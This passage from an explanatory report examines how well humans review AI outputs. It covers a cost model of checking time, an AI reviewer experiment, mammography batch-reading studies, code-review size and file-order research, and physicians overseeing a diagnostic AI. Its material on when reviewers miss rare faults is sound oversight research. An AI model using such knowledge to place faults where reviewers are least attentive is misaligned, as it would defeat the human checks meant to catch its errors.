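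V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c]

The worker should keep checking for as long as another minute saves more than a minute of later trouble. The best checking time is:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate q is below q†, the best checking time is zero. Above q†, the worker misses a share q†/q of the faults, so the share of all drafts that go out with a fault is q × q†/q = q†, whatever the error rate. As long as the error rate stays above q†, a better model saves checking time but doesn't reduce this share.

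The table uses Lijo's example, in which finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. These values make q† about 0.85%.

| Faulty drafts | Best checking time per draft | Share of faults caught | Faults that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
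| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

The hit rate falls from 92% to 15% even though the worker follows the model's recommendations exactly. A low hit rate on rare faults may therefore mean that the reviewer has correctly judged that more checking isn't worth the time, rather than that they were careless.

The result depends on the assumptions that each draft has at most one fault that matters, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. It also depends on the worker knowing the true error rate and deciding in advance how long to check. Lijo finds that the escape rate no longer stays fixed if the chance of finding a fault follows a different curve. If the worker stops at the first fault instead of using the full time, the share of drafts with an escaped fault rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%.

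The least realistic assumption may be that the worker counts all the time lost to a missed fault, since it is often someone else who loses that time. If the worker considers only 60 of the 600 minutes, q† rises to 10%, and they would check nothing at any error rate in the table, which might suit them but not the organisation.

Workers may also be wrong about the error rate. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once later time losses are included, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. A worker who underestimates the AI's reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

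Lijo tested parts of the argument on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings, with instructions that set a cost for each check and each missed error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but 96% of its reviews covered either every figure or none. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained errors. The reviewer let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs when Lijo told it the rate was 3%, and in none when he told it the true rate. The experiment couldn't test the claim that a better model leaves the escape rate unchanged, because the reviewer caught every error whenever it checked all the figures. The results are also weak evidence about people, who aren't normally given written costs for checking.

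### One fault in 200

Suppose one AI output in 200 is faulty and a reviewer checks outputs in batches of 50. If faults occur independently, about 78% of batches contain no faulty outputs, 20% contain one, and 3% contain two or more.

A reviewer who catches 70% of faults will find none in 84% of batches, and one who catches only 30% will find none in 93%, so neither can easily judge how well they are doing. Over 1,000 items, the first catches 3.5 faults on average and the second 1.5, but chance could easily hide that difference.

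Reviewers get no immediate signal when they miss a fault. They approve the item and move on, just as they would if it were sound. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) note in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that people searching in real workplaces often know only about the targets they find. Reviewers may learn about false alarms more easily, because the person whose work they rejected has a reason to object. This feedback could push reviewers towards approval.

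Even a batch known to contain no faults is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If one output in 20 were faulty, about 8% of batches of 50 would still contain no faults. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts carefully and find no faults to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. A reviewer who relaxes after a few clean batches is relying on much less evidence.

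### Choice or failure?

Rational inattention is a deliberate choice to check less because more checking isn't worth the effort, whereas in a failure of attention the reviewer misses faults they meant to catch. In both cases, an organisation may see only quick approvals and a low hit rate.

The search experiments suggest that people do not fully choose how carefully they look. If they missed rare targets only because they stopped early to save time, a forced delay should remove the effect. Becker and colleagues report that a delay did not eliminate it, though looking carefully during the delay would still have taken effort. A researcher on the mammography work argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Incentives do make some difference, however. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports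 that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, although prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

Performance at work is just as hard to interpret. Lijo discusses a trial in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60.0% of those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. The consultants who used AI also finished faster. They may have trusted it too much, or cared little about getting an experimental task right. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations, and suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate.

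An experiment could test whether human reviewers miss rare faults because they choose to check less, because they overestimate the AI, or because they fail to notice faults in what they check. Researchers would give every reviewer the same AI outputs, with known faults, and record which parts each person opened. They would randomly vary the penalty for a missed fault and whether reviewers knew the true error rate. If reviewers were choosing how much to check, a higher penalty should make them open more parts and miss fewer faults. If they had been overestimating the AI, learning the true error rate should have a similar effect. If they still missed faults in parts they had opened, despite a high penalty, an accurate error rate and enough time, failure to notice would be the better explanation. The experiment would have to be large, because at a rate of one fault in 200, about 6,000 reviews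 are needed to include 30 faults.

A higher penalty might also stop people's minds from wandering, so an improvement wouldn't prove that the earlier inattention was deliberate. Researchers could therefore ask reviewers to estimate how many faults they had missed. Someone who skipped checks on purpose should know that some faults probably got through. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants showed little sign of knowing this. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, yet their average confidence on tasks with undetected faults fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

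## What three million mammogram readings show about batch size

The strongest field evidence on batch size comes from breast screening. Specialists read long runs of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and detect cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Software records the time of each verdict, and biopsies and cancer registries later show whether many of the verdicts were correct. The specialists also know that a missed cancer could harm a real patient, which was not true in the six radiology experiments.

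These readers looked at patients' images with no AI assessment to accept or reject, which could matter a great deal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see when software had tagged an examination as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those examinations and 30 seconds on ones the software had left unclassified. The tagged examinations were probably easier, but the readers may also have relied on the tag. The studies below can't show how an AI assessment affects a reader.

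For their 2024 paper on breast screening in England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier real-world studies of vigilance: two of radar operators, one of airport baggage screeners and one of Norwegian radiologists. In the baggage study, one group worked their usual 20 minutes, while the other worked for up to an hour and chose when to stop. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats.

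### The Norwegian readings

In Norway, two radiologists independently score each woman's mammograms from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to call the woman back for tests. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. Each woman's set of mammograms is one item, and a score of 2 or more is a flag. A batch ended when a radiologist went at least 15 minutes without entering a score. The programme set no maximum batch size, and about a quarter of the readings came from batches of more than 120.

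A reading counted as a miss only if the other radiologist flagged the same woman and tests then confirmed cancer. If both radiologists missed a cancer, both readings counted as correct approvals. The hit rates below are therefore too high, though they can still show a trend.

In the raw figures, radiologists caught 266 of 267 cancers when they read a single case on its own, compared with 84% in batches of more than 120. These results are hard to compare because the single cases included 47.7 detected cancers per 1,000 readings, about 11 times the average. A case read on its own probably came from a woman someone was already worried about.

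The start of each batch has a similar problem. Radiologists caught 93.2% of the known cancers in the first three positions and 83.7% after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists sometimes read a worrying case first because a co-worker had pointed it out. They left the first three positions out of their statistical model, which adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. An organisation comparing its own short and long review batches could get a similarly misleading result if its reviewers pull out suspicious items and handle them separately.

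The table gives the model's estimates for four positions in a batch. The last two columns show d′ and the criterion, calculated from those estimates.

| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

At the 10th position, the hit rate of 88.6% and the false-alarm rate of 5.2% have z values of 1.21 and −1.63, so d′ is 2.83 and the criterion c is 0.21. By the 300th, the z values are 0.93 and −1.85, so d′ is about 2.78 and c is about 0.46. Almost all of the change was therefore in the criterion, as on the first of the two invented afternoons.

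The small fall in d′ may not be real. If d′ had stayed at 2.83 while the false-alarm rate fell to 3.2%, the hit rate at the 300th position would have been 83.6%. That is within the estimate's confidence interval of 81.0% to 83.8%, so a change in the criterion alone could explain the whole decline. But the calculation pools 148 radiologists with different criteria and uses a hit rate that omits cancers both readers missed, so it is better evidence about the direction of the change than about the exact value of d′.

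Suppose five of 1,000 women have cancer. At the rates for the 10th position in a batch, one radiologist would flag 4.4 of the cancers and 52 healthy women on average. At the rates for the 300th position, the radiologist would flag 4.1 cancers and 32 healthy women. The radiologist avoids about 64 false alarms for each extra cancer missed, and the second reader may still catch that cancer.

Radiologists also sped up. The median reading time was 35 seconds at the 10th position, 27 at the 60th and 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the effect of position on the odds of detecting a cancer and 8% of the effect on false alarms. Most of the change must have another cause, such as a growing expectation that the next case will be normal.

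The researchers suggest that batches of about 60 to 70 mammograms might be best. They base this partly on laboratory findings about when vigilance falls, converting that time into a number of mammograms at 20 to 30 seconds each. Their own estimates don't point to a particular limit. The hit rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten cases between the 10th and the 200th, with no sudden drop at any position, though a model that fits one smooth trend would be unlikely to reveal one.

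### Reversing the order in England

An English trial tested whether a decline in vigilance within a batch was causing the screening programme to miss cancers. In England, too, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so both would be least vigilant for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) proposed a remedy in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. The second reader would work backwards, so the women at the end of one reader's batch would come at the start of the other's. The readers should then disagree more often, and centres should find more cancers overall after colleagues settled those disagreements.

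The software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so a reader working backwards could not tell which group the batch belonged to. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, and the median batch had 35 cases.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) report in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that reversing the order made no detectable difference. Centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of about 0.05 percentage points, which earlier records from eight centres had suggested. Disagreement rates were also similar, at 3.43% with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. The result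 was the same for batches that were neither reader's first of the day, and at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict.

*Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by NIHR, the British body that funded the trial, concludes that vigilance does not fall within about 40 readings. However, the data do not rule out a small fall. The odds that the first reader would detect a cancer were 1.3% lower at the 40th case than at the first, with a confidence interval from 7.1% lower to 4.8% higher. In Norway, the hit rate fell by 0.6 percentage points between the 10th case and the 40th, a change too small for the English trial to have detected.

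Readers, however, wanted to call women back less often as they worked through a batch. One reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th. On this evidence, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggested in 2016 that batches of up to 60 are likely to be beneficial.

### Two hundred cases without a break

English readers often work through several of these batches in a row. For the 2024 reanalysis of the trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches unless the reader had gone 20 minutes without entering a verdict, which let them follow performance over as many as 200 cases. They also counted cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening, so their measure of sensitivity included cancers that both readers had missed.

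Neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity fell significantly during a run of cases. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The mean reading time per case also fell, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1.

Recall rates fell over the batch whether readers worked through the list forwards or backwards, so the decline can't be explained just by women with less suspicious mammograms having later appointments. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only runs above a given length, so it can't simply reflect readers with low recall rates working longer. The English data are therefore better evidence than the Norwegian data that time on task itself changes how often readers flag mammograms.

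In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between recall rates of 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 women. Taylor-Phillips et al. call these recalls unnecessary. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the figure is based on one reader's decision alone, and colleagues overrule some recalls when the two readers disagree.

### What a break changes

Breaks partly reversed the fall in recalls. The recall rate fell from about 5% at the start of the working day, after at least eight hours without reading, to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers counted every gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the rate fell from 4.7% at the start of a run of readings to 3.2% at the end. Readers wrongly flagged 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day, compared with 4.3% in the first 30 after a break of 20 minutes or more. A short break therefore seems to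 undo less of the fall than a night away from work.

A smaller study had found the same pattern before the trial began. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre. The readers recalled more women in the first 10 cases after a break of over an hour than in the next 10. The sample was too small to show whether they also found more cancers.

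The larger dataset shows no such gain. The cancer detection rate stayed roughly level through a run, however long a gap had to be to count as a break. If continuous reading had depleted the readers' attention, a rest should have restored their ability to detect cancers. The main effect was on the criterion, the threshold for flagging a case, which fell again after a break. A reviewer of AI outputs who starts flagging more after lunch might look more careful, but only seeded errors could show whether the extra flags include more real faults.

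Readers in both countries chose their own breaks, and the software recorded only the gaps between verdicts. A reader might have spent a 20-minute gap resting, seeing patients or answering email. People who felt tired could stop before their performance suffered, which would hide a decline that would appear in a compulsory long session. The English results support letting experts choose when to stop, but they don't show that assigning readers 200 cases in a row would be harmless.

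### Do the two countries disagree?

The English data are compatible with a decline in cancer detection as large as Norway's, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no significant vigilance decrement in England and contrast this with the small loss of sensitivity in Norway. For England, they estimate that each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Between the 10th case and the 200th, the odds therefore fell by about 7%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Over the same stretch in Norway, detected cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, or about 10%.

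Signal detection theory also predicts some drop in the hit rate in England, because a higher criterion must lower the hit rate if d′ stays the same. The 2024 paper reports a rising criterion with no matching change in d′, and explains it with the multiple-decision model, in which readers stop searching sooner and demand more evidence. On the first run of the day, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. In the simple signal detection model, a reader who began with a hit rate of 80% would end at about 76%. A drop of that size could go unnoticed even among a million women, because so few of them have cancer.

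If the countries do differ, several features of the studies could explain why. The English analysis of sensitivity included interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments, and the Norwegian analysis left them out. This probably doesn't explain the steeper decline in Norway, because leaving them out is more likely to hide a decline than to create one. Two tired radiologists who read in the same order would tend to miss the same cancers late in the batch, and the Norwegian data would count those women as healthy. Not every interval cancer is a reading error, since radiologists in previous studies who reviewed the earlier mammograms classified only about a quarter of these cancers as missed.

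Reading time is a more plausible reason. English readers took a median of 36 seconds per case overall, while the Norwegian median had already fallen to 27 seconds by the 60th case. Readers who start with more time can speed up with less risk of skipping something important. However, speed accounted for only an estimated 17% of the effect on detection in the Norwegian data, which limits how much reading time can explain.

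Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put more weight on each country's threshold for flagging a case. Becoming slightly stricter mostly removes false alarms if readers already recall women with minimal signs of cancer, but causes them to miss more cancers if they were stricter to begin with. The published rates give this explanation little support, because the Norwegian radiologists wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy women early in a batch, slightly more than the English readers did. The comparison is rough, since flagged cases go to a meeting in Norway, while flagging a case in England means recommending recall.

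The 2024 paper also cites different cancer detection rates, which it prints as 42 per thousand women in Norway and 88 in England. Both figures are about ten times too high. The studies' counts give about 4 per thousand readings in Norway and 8 per thousand women in England. These rates use different units, and because each Norwegian woman had two readings, the Norwegian rate is about 4.9 per thousand when counted by examination. English women wait three years between screenings and Norwegian women two, so more cancers have time to develop in England.

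Norwegian radiologists could also sort their lists and read difficult or suspicious cases early. The English trial software recorded cases that readers took out of order, and the 2024 analysis excluded them. In Norway, dropping the first three positions may not have fully solved this problem. The model's estimates of hits and misses add up to 4.6 known cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position and 4.1 at the 300th. Either later cases included fewer cancers, or both radiologists missed more of them. If radiologists had moved the obvious cancers forward, the remaining ones would be harder to see, and the hit rate would fall even if nobody read any differently.

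### Harder images

Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and assembles them into a stack of thin slices, so the reader has many more images to look through in each examination. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) studied how readers' performance changes over a batch of these examinations in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*. According to AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, the data covered 121,652 examinations read by 15 radiologists and included 1,081 cancers.

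The false-alarm rate and reading time both changed as the batch went on. Iima and Satake describe the result in the title of their commentary, *Sequential Reading Effects in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis: Improving False-Positive Rates Without Compromising Cancer Detection*. But with 1,081 cancers, the study could detect only a fairly large drop in cancer detection. If half the cancers came early and half late, and readers caught about 85%, the difference between the two hit rates would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Norwegian hit rate fell by less than three points between the 10th position and the 150th, so this study could have missed a drop of that size.

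Abbey and colleagues attribute the changes to perceptual adaptation, in which a reader's visual system adjusts to what the images have in common. They had proposed the same explanation for a smaller Dutch study, *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, where readers became faster and less suspicious as the batch went on. If adaptation makes abnormalities stand out, d′ should rise, but in the Norwegian estimates the criterion changed instead. Adapting to the look of images may also be of little help to people reviewing AI-generated code or clinical notes.

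Harder images may tire readers sooner. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* cites an experiment in which readers blinked more often, a sign of visual fatigue, after 20 tomosynthesis cases. That doesn't establish that they missed more cancers. Tiredness can also lead readers to flag more cases. The ASCO Post's *Role of Radiologist Experience and Fatigue Level in Recommending Additional Imaging* reports that less experienced radiologists recommended extra imaging more often when they read tomosynthesis later in the day. A long day may therefore affect reviewers differently than a long batch does, at least while they are still learning the task.

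The clearest sign that readers get worse after a certain number of items comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, trained 43 mammogram readers to interpret a shortened form of breast MRI. Each then read the same 125 scans in a random order, in batches of any size they chose. Accuracy (the share of breasts classified correctly) tended to fall after more than 50 scans in a batch. The false-alarm rate changed significantly with position in the batch. The hit rate tended to fall, but chance could explain that (p = 0.08).

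Accuracy is an imprecise measure here because about 78% of the breasts were healthy, so a change in the false alarm rate affects it more than an equal change in the hit rate does. Readers also learned the right answer after every scan, which screening readers don't, and they knew that the set had more cancers than usual. As they learned, those with no earlier training raised fewer and fewer false alarms throughout the set, which could partly hide the effect of a long batch.

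Because readers chose their own batch sizes, those who read many scans at once may have differed from the rest. Jones and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 15 people who read all 125 scans in one batch, and found a similar pattern. But 15 readers and one set of scans aren't enough to establish that the turning point is exactly 50.

Jones and colleagues suggest that 50 is lower than the 60 to 70 proposed for mammograms because each MRI scan has more images to review and so tires readers sooner. The MRI readers' accuracy did begin to fall after fewer items, but by then they had worked for roughly twice as long as 60 to 70 mammograms take. The median reader spent 173 minutes on the 125 scans, including time looking at the answers, so 50 scans took a little over an hour. At the Norwegian reading speeds, 60 to 70 mammograms take about half an hour.

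Neither number therefore applies directly to other kinds of items. Fifty single-command permission requests might take a few minutes to review, while 50 code changes could take several days. To find its own limit, a team would have to measure hits and false alarms by position in the batch for each kind of item it reviews, and record how much material each item contains.

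## How much material one review can hold: code changes and long documents

Sets of mammograms are all about the same size, but a code change can be one line or a thousand, so the number of changes in a batch is a poor measure of how much the reviewer has to read. Most of the evidence on item size comes from reviews of human-written code and technical documents, so it applies to AI outputs only by analogy. The exception is a 2025 study of physicians who checked long AI-written notes.

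### The 200-to-400-line rule

A common rule in software is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's MeetingPlace conferencing software for ten months, ending in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises results from 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco its review software, ran the analysis and wrote the summary.

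The software recorded the number of lines in each review, the hours people spent on it and the defects they logged. Smart Bear used defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, as a measure of how well each review had worked. Density fell sharply when a review exceeded 200 lines and was also lower when reviewers read faster. Smart Bear advised developers to review about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after an hour.

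Smart Bear calculated the one-hour limit by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, so the limit is not a separate finding. Smart Bear then argued that the result made the whole study more credible, because people are known to lose concentration after 60 to 90 minutes.

The combined change at Bashi AI had 1,325 lines, more than three times the recommended limit for one review. But the average review at Cisco was almost as large, at 1,280 lines (3.2 million divided by 2,500). Either many reviews exceeded the limit or a few very large ones raised the average.

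Defect density measures how many defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. It doesn't show the hit rate, which is the share of all defects they found, because nobody counted the ones they missed. Suppose a change contains 200 lines of new logic with 10 defects, and the reviewer finds 7. The density is 35 per 1,000 lines, and the hit rate is 70%. If the change also includes 800 lines in which a tool has correctly renamed a variable, and the reviewer finds the same 7 defects, the density drops to 7 per 1,000 lines but the hit rate is still 70%.

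Developers at Cisco decided how large each change would be, so large and small changes may have contained different kinds of code. Smart Bear expects at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that a high defect density can also mean that the code is complex, or so important that reviewers point out every small problem. If developers tend to edit risky code a few lines at a time, small reviews will have high defect densities even if reviewers are no more alert than in large ones.

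Another of Smart Bear's results shows why a low defect density may not mean a poor review. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found almost no defects in that code. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers disputing the notes and considering other parts of the code, so it concluded that the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes. If that is right, a low density in large reviews could also mean that the code was cleaner.

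The rule leaves out a trade-off in reading speed. Smart Bear says to expect about 15 defects an hour, and more only in reviews of under 150 lines. At 15 an hour, a reviewer who covers 300 lines in an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and one who covers 1,000 lines finds 15 per 1,000. The slower reviewer leaves fewer defects in the lines they cover but doesn't find more per hour, and someone still has to read the other 700 lines.

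The article leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to Cohen's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley was wary of the book's chapter on the study, which he thought read a little like a sales pitch. The Cisco data support keeping reviews small as a reasonable precaution, but they don't show that detection gets worse at 200 or 400 lines.

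### Formal inspections and pages per hour

Software engineers had set similar limits decades earlier. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal inspection, in which members of a small team each read a piece of work and then go through it together in a meeting. According to Cohen's book, Fagan's procedure covered up to 250 lines at a time. *Inspection rate*, a 1997 University of Washington lecture slide, gives rates of 500 statements an hour for an introductory overview, 125 for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the meeting. At these rates, 500 statements take each person nine to ten and a half hours. A team of four would need about 40 person-hours, as the slide also estimates.

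Smart Bear's recommended maximum of 400 to 500 lines an hour is about four times as fast as an inspection meeting. Some of the gap arises because Cohen counts every line in a file, including comments and blank lines, while the slide counts statements. He told Dr. Dobb's that Cisco's reviews saved more than six hours each compared with formal inspections and found the same density of defects. This is hard to reconcile with his company's advice to slow down, because if reviewers can spend far less time on the same code and find as many defects, pace matters less than the Cisco results suggest.

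NASA has measured the pace of inspections in pages, because many of its inspections cover requirements and designs. Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990), in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, examined 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The more pages a team inspected at once, the fewer defects it found per page. The laboratory limited meetings to two hours and advised teams to cover no more than 40 pages. In two hours, a team can spend six minutes a page on 20 pages but only three on 40, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pace. The type of document might also have contributed, because requirements had the most defects per page and code had far fewer. Only 34 of the 203 inspections were of code.

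Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested NASA's recommended range of pages per hour on a larger set of inspections. Up to 1994, teams that kept within the range found an average of 15.6 defects per inspection, compared with 7.4 for teams that didn't. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could explain. Only 23 of the later inspections kept within the range, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

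In the two periods together, teams within the range found 1.84 defects per page and the others found 0.30. But the teams within the range spent about 15 staff hours on each inspection instead of 5, and found fewer defects per hour of effort (1.1 compared with 1.8). The Cisco figures show a similar trade-off, in which slower reviewers find more of the defects in each page but cover less material in the same time.

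There was less support for the two-hour limit. Teams found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings that ran over two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones. They also found more defects per page in the longer meetings. But some of these "meetings" were probably several short sessions added together, so the results don't show that teams can concentrate for longer than two hours.

NASA's inspection standard (2013) kept both limits, telling teams to choose an amount of material they can cover in about two hours without exceeding a maximum pace. It says that teams become much less effective after two hours, which Shull and Seaman's data had not shown. It cites a later analysis by Shull (2012) for the effect of pace on recent projects. NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013) adds that teams should divide a document that exceeds the size limit and inspect each part separately.

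### First file, last file

Reviewers may not pay equal attention to every part of a change, even one small enough to meet these limits. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether a fault is harder to find when its file comes last.

Researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long and together under 300 lines. The first and last files each contained one fault, which the participants didn't know about in advance. For about half the participants, the researchers renamed these two files so that they swapped places.

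One fault was a corner case, an unusual value that the code didn't handle. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other fault was a missing "break" statement. This statement makes a program leave a list of alternatives once it has found the right one, and without it the program charged British customers double for shipping.

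| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position had a statistically significant effect only for the corner case. The odds of finding it (the number of people who did, divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower when its file came last. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) restates this as people being 64% more likely to find faults in the first file, but odds and likelihood are different measures. The share of people who found the corner case fell by 25 percentage points.

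For the missing break, the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one for the corner case, so it doesn't show that position matters for one type of fault and not the other. Across both types, participants found 57% of the faults in first position and 40% of those in last position.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This suggests they examined the last file less thoroughly, though they may have needed extra time at the start to understand the change. More than 70% said the file's position made no difference to whether they found each fault. Fregnan and colleagues suggest declining attention or an overloaded working memory as explanations, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It also excluded people who stopped partway, and those who spent less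 than ten minutes and made no comments, so hurried reviewers may behave differently.

The same researchers analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that later files received fewer comments. They adjusted for differences such as the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests, since test files tend to come late in the alphabet. However, a file can also receive few comments because it has few faults, so the experiment is better evidence that reviewers miss faults.

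### Would a different order help?

In a survey of 1,355 developers published in April 2026 (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, *Breaking the Alphabet*), only 10% thought alphabetical order was best for changes with several files, and 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs. These opinions about detection may be unreliable, since most participants in the file-position experiment misjudged how position had affected them.

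In September, the same researchers published *Does Order Matter?*, which looked for the consequences in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. The gap is small, and position may not explain all of it. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th, and very large pull requests had higher rates of later bug fixes anyway. Also, more than half of all files later appeared in a bug fix, so many of those fixes may have nothing to do with what the reviewer missed.

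Reviewers spread their comments more thinly over large changes. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Rahman and colleagues conclude that visible review activity is a poor guide to whether a review has prevented defects.

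Neither of these studies tested a different order, so they don't show that reordering improves detection. The closest evidence is the experiment with the two faults, where moving the corner case from last place to first raised its detection from 36% to 61%. Some file always has to come last, so a new order will help mainly if it puts the files most likely to contain serious faults first. To do that, a tool has to predict where the faults are before anyone reviews the code.

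### Faults spread over several places

Reviewers could find each fault in the file-position experiment by looking at one file. There are other faults, which software researchers call delocalised defects, that reviewers can find only by comparing separate parts of a change.

Suppose a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars. Three hundred lines later, in another file, the code still treats the result as dollars. Each part looks correct when read alone. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to notice the new unit, remember it while reading unrelated code, and recall it on reaching the second file. Catching the fault in the membership discount relies much less on memory, because the comment and the faulty condition are only a few lines apart.

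In a controlled experiment, Baum and colleagues compared developers' working memory capacity with the defects they found in code review. Fregnan and colleagues report that developers with greater capacity found more delocalised defects, while capacity was only weakly associated with finding other types. This fits the idea that finding delocalised defects requires reviewers to hold more in mind. But the result is a correlation across developers, and those with greater capacity may have other abilities that help them find such defects.

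If working memory is the limit, line count can be a misleading measure of how hard a code change is to review. A change with 5 files has 10 pairs of files that could conflict, one with 10 files has 45, and one with 20 has 190. Most pairs will be unrelated, but the reviewer may not know which ones matter before reading them. A 400-line change in one self-contained file could be easier to check than 150 lines spread across a dozen connected files.

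This also complicates the usual advice to split large items. If the new function is in one review and the code that uses it is in another, each review is shorter, but both reviewers may miss the conflict. At Bashi AI, the engineer who approved a redesign as eight separate pull requests had less to read at a time but had to remember the earlier ones to see how they fitted together. The combined change put everything in one place but exceeded every size limit. Splitting is safest where the parts are mostly unrelated, or where someone also checks how they connect.

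*Does Order Matter?* offers weak support for this concern. Files were least likely to need a later bug fix when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. But developers may also make many of their smallest changes to files that are already bug-prone, which would raise the rate of later fixes regardless of review quality.

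### Physicians checking long AI-written notes

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested physician review of longer AI outputs in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The researchers, most of them at Google, built g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat without giving them medical advice. It then writes a clinical note, with the patient's history, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads the note and the draft message alongside the chat transcript, edits them, and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

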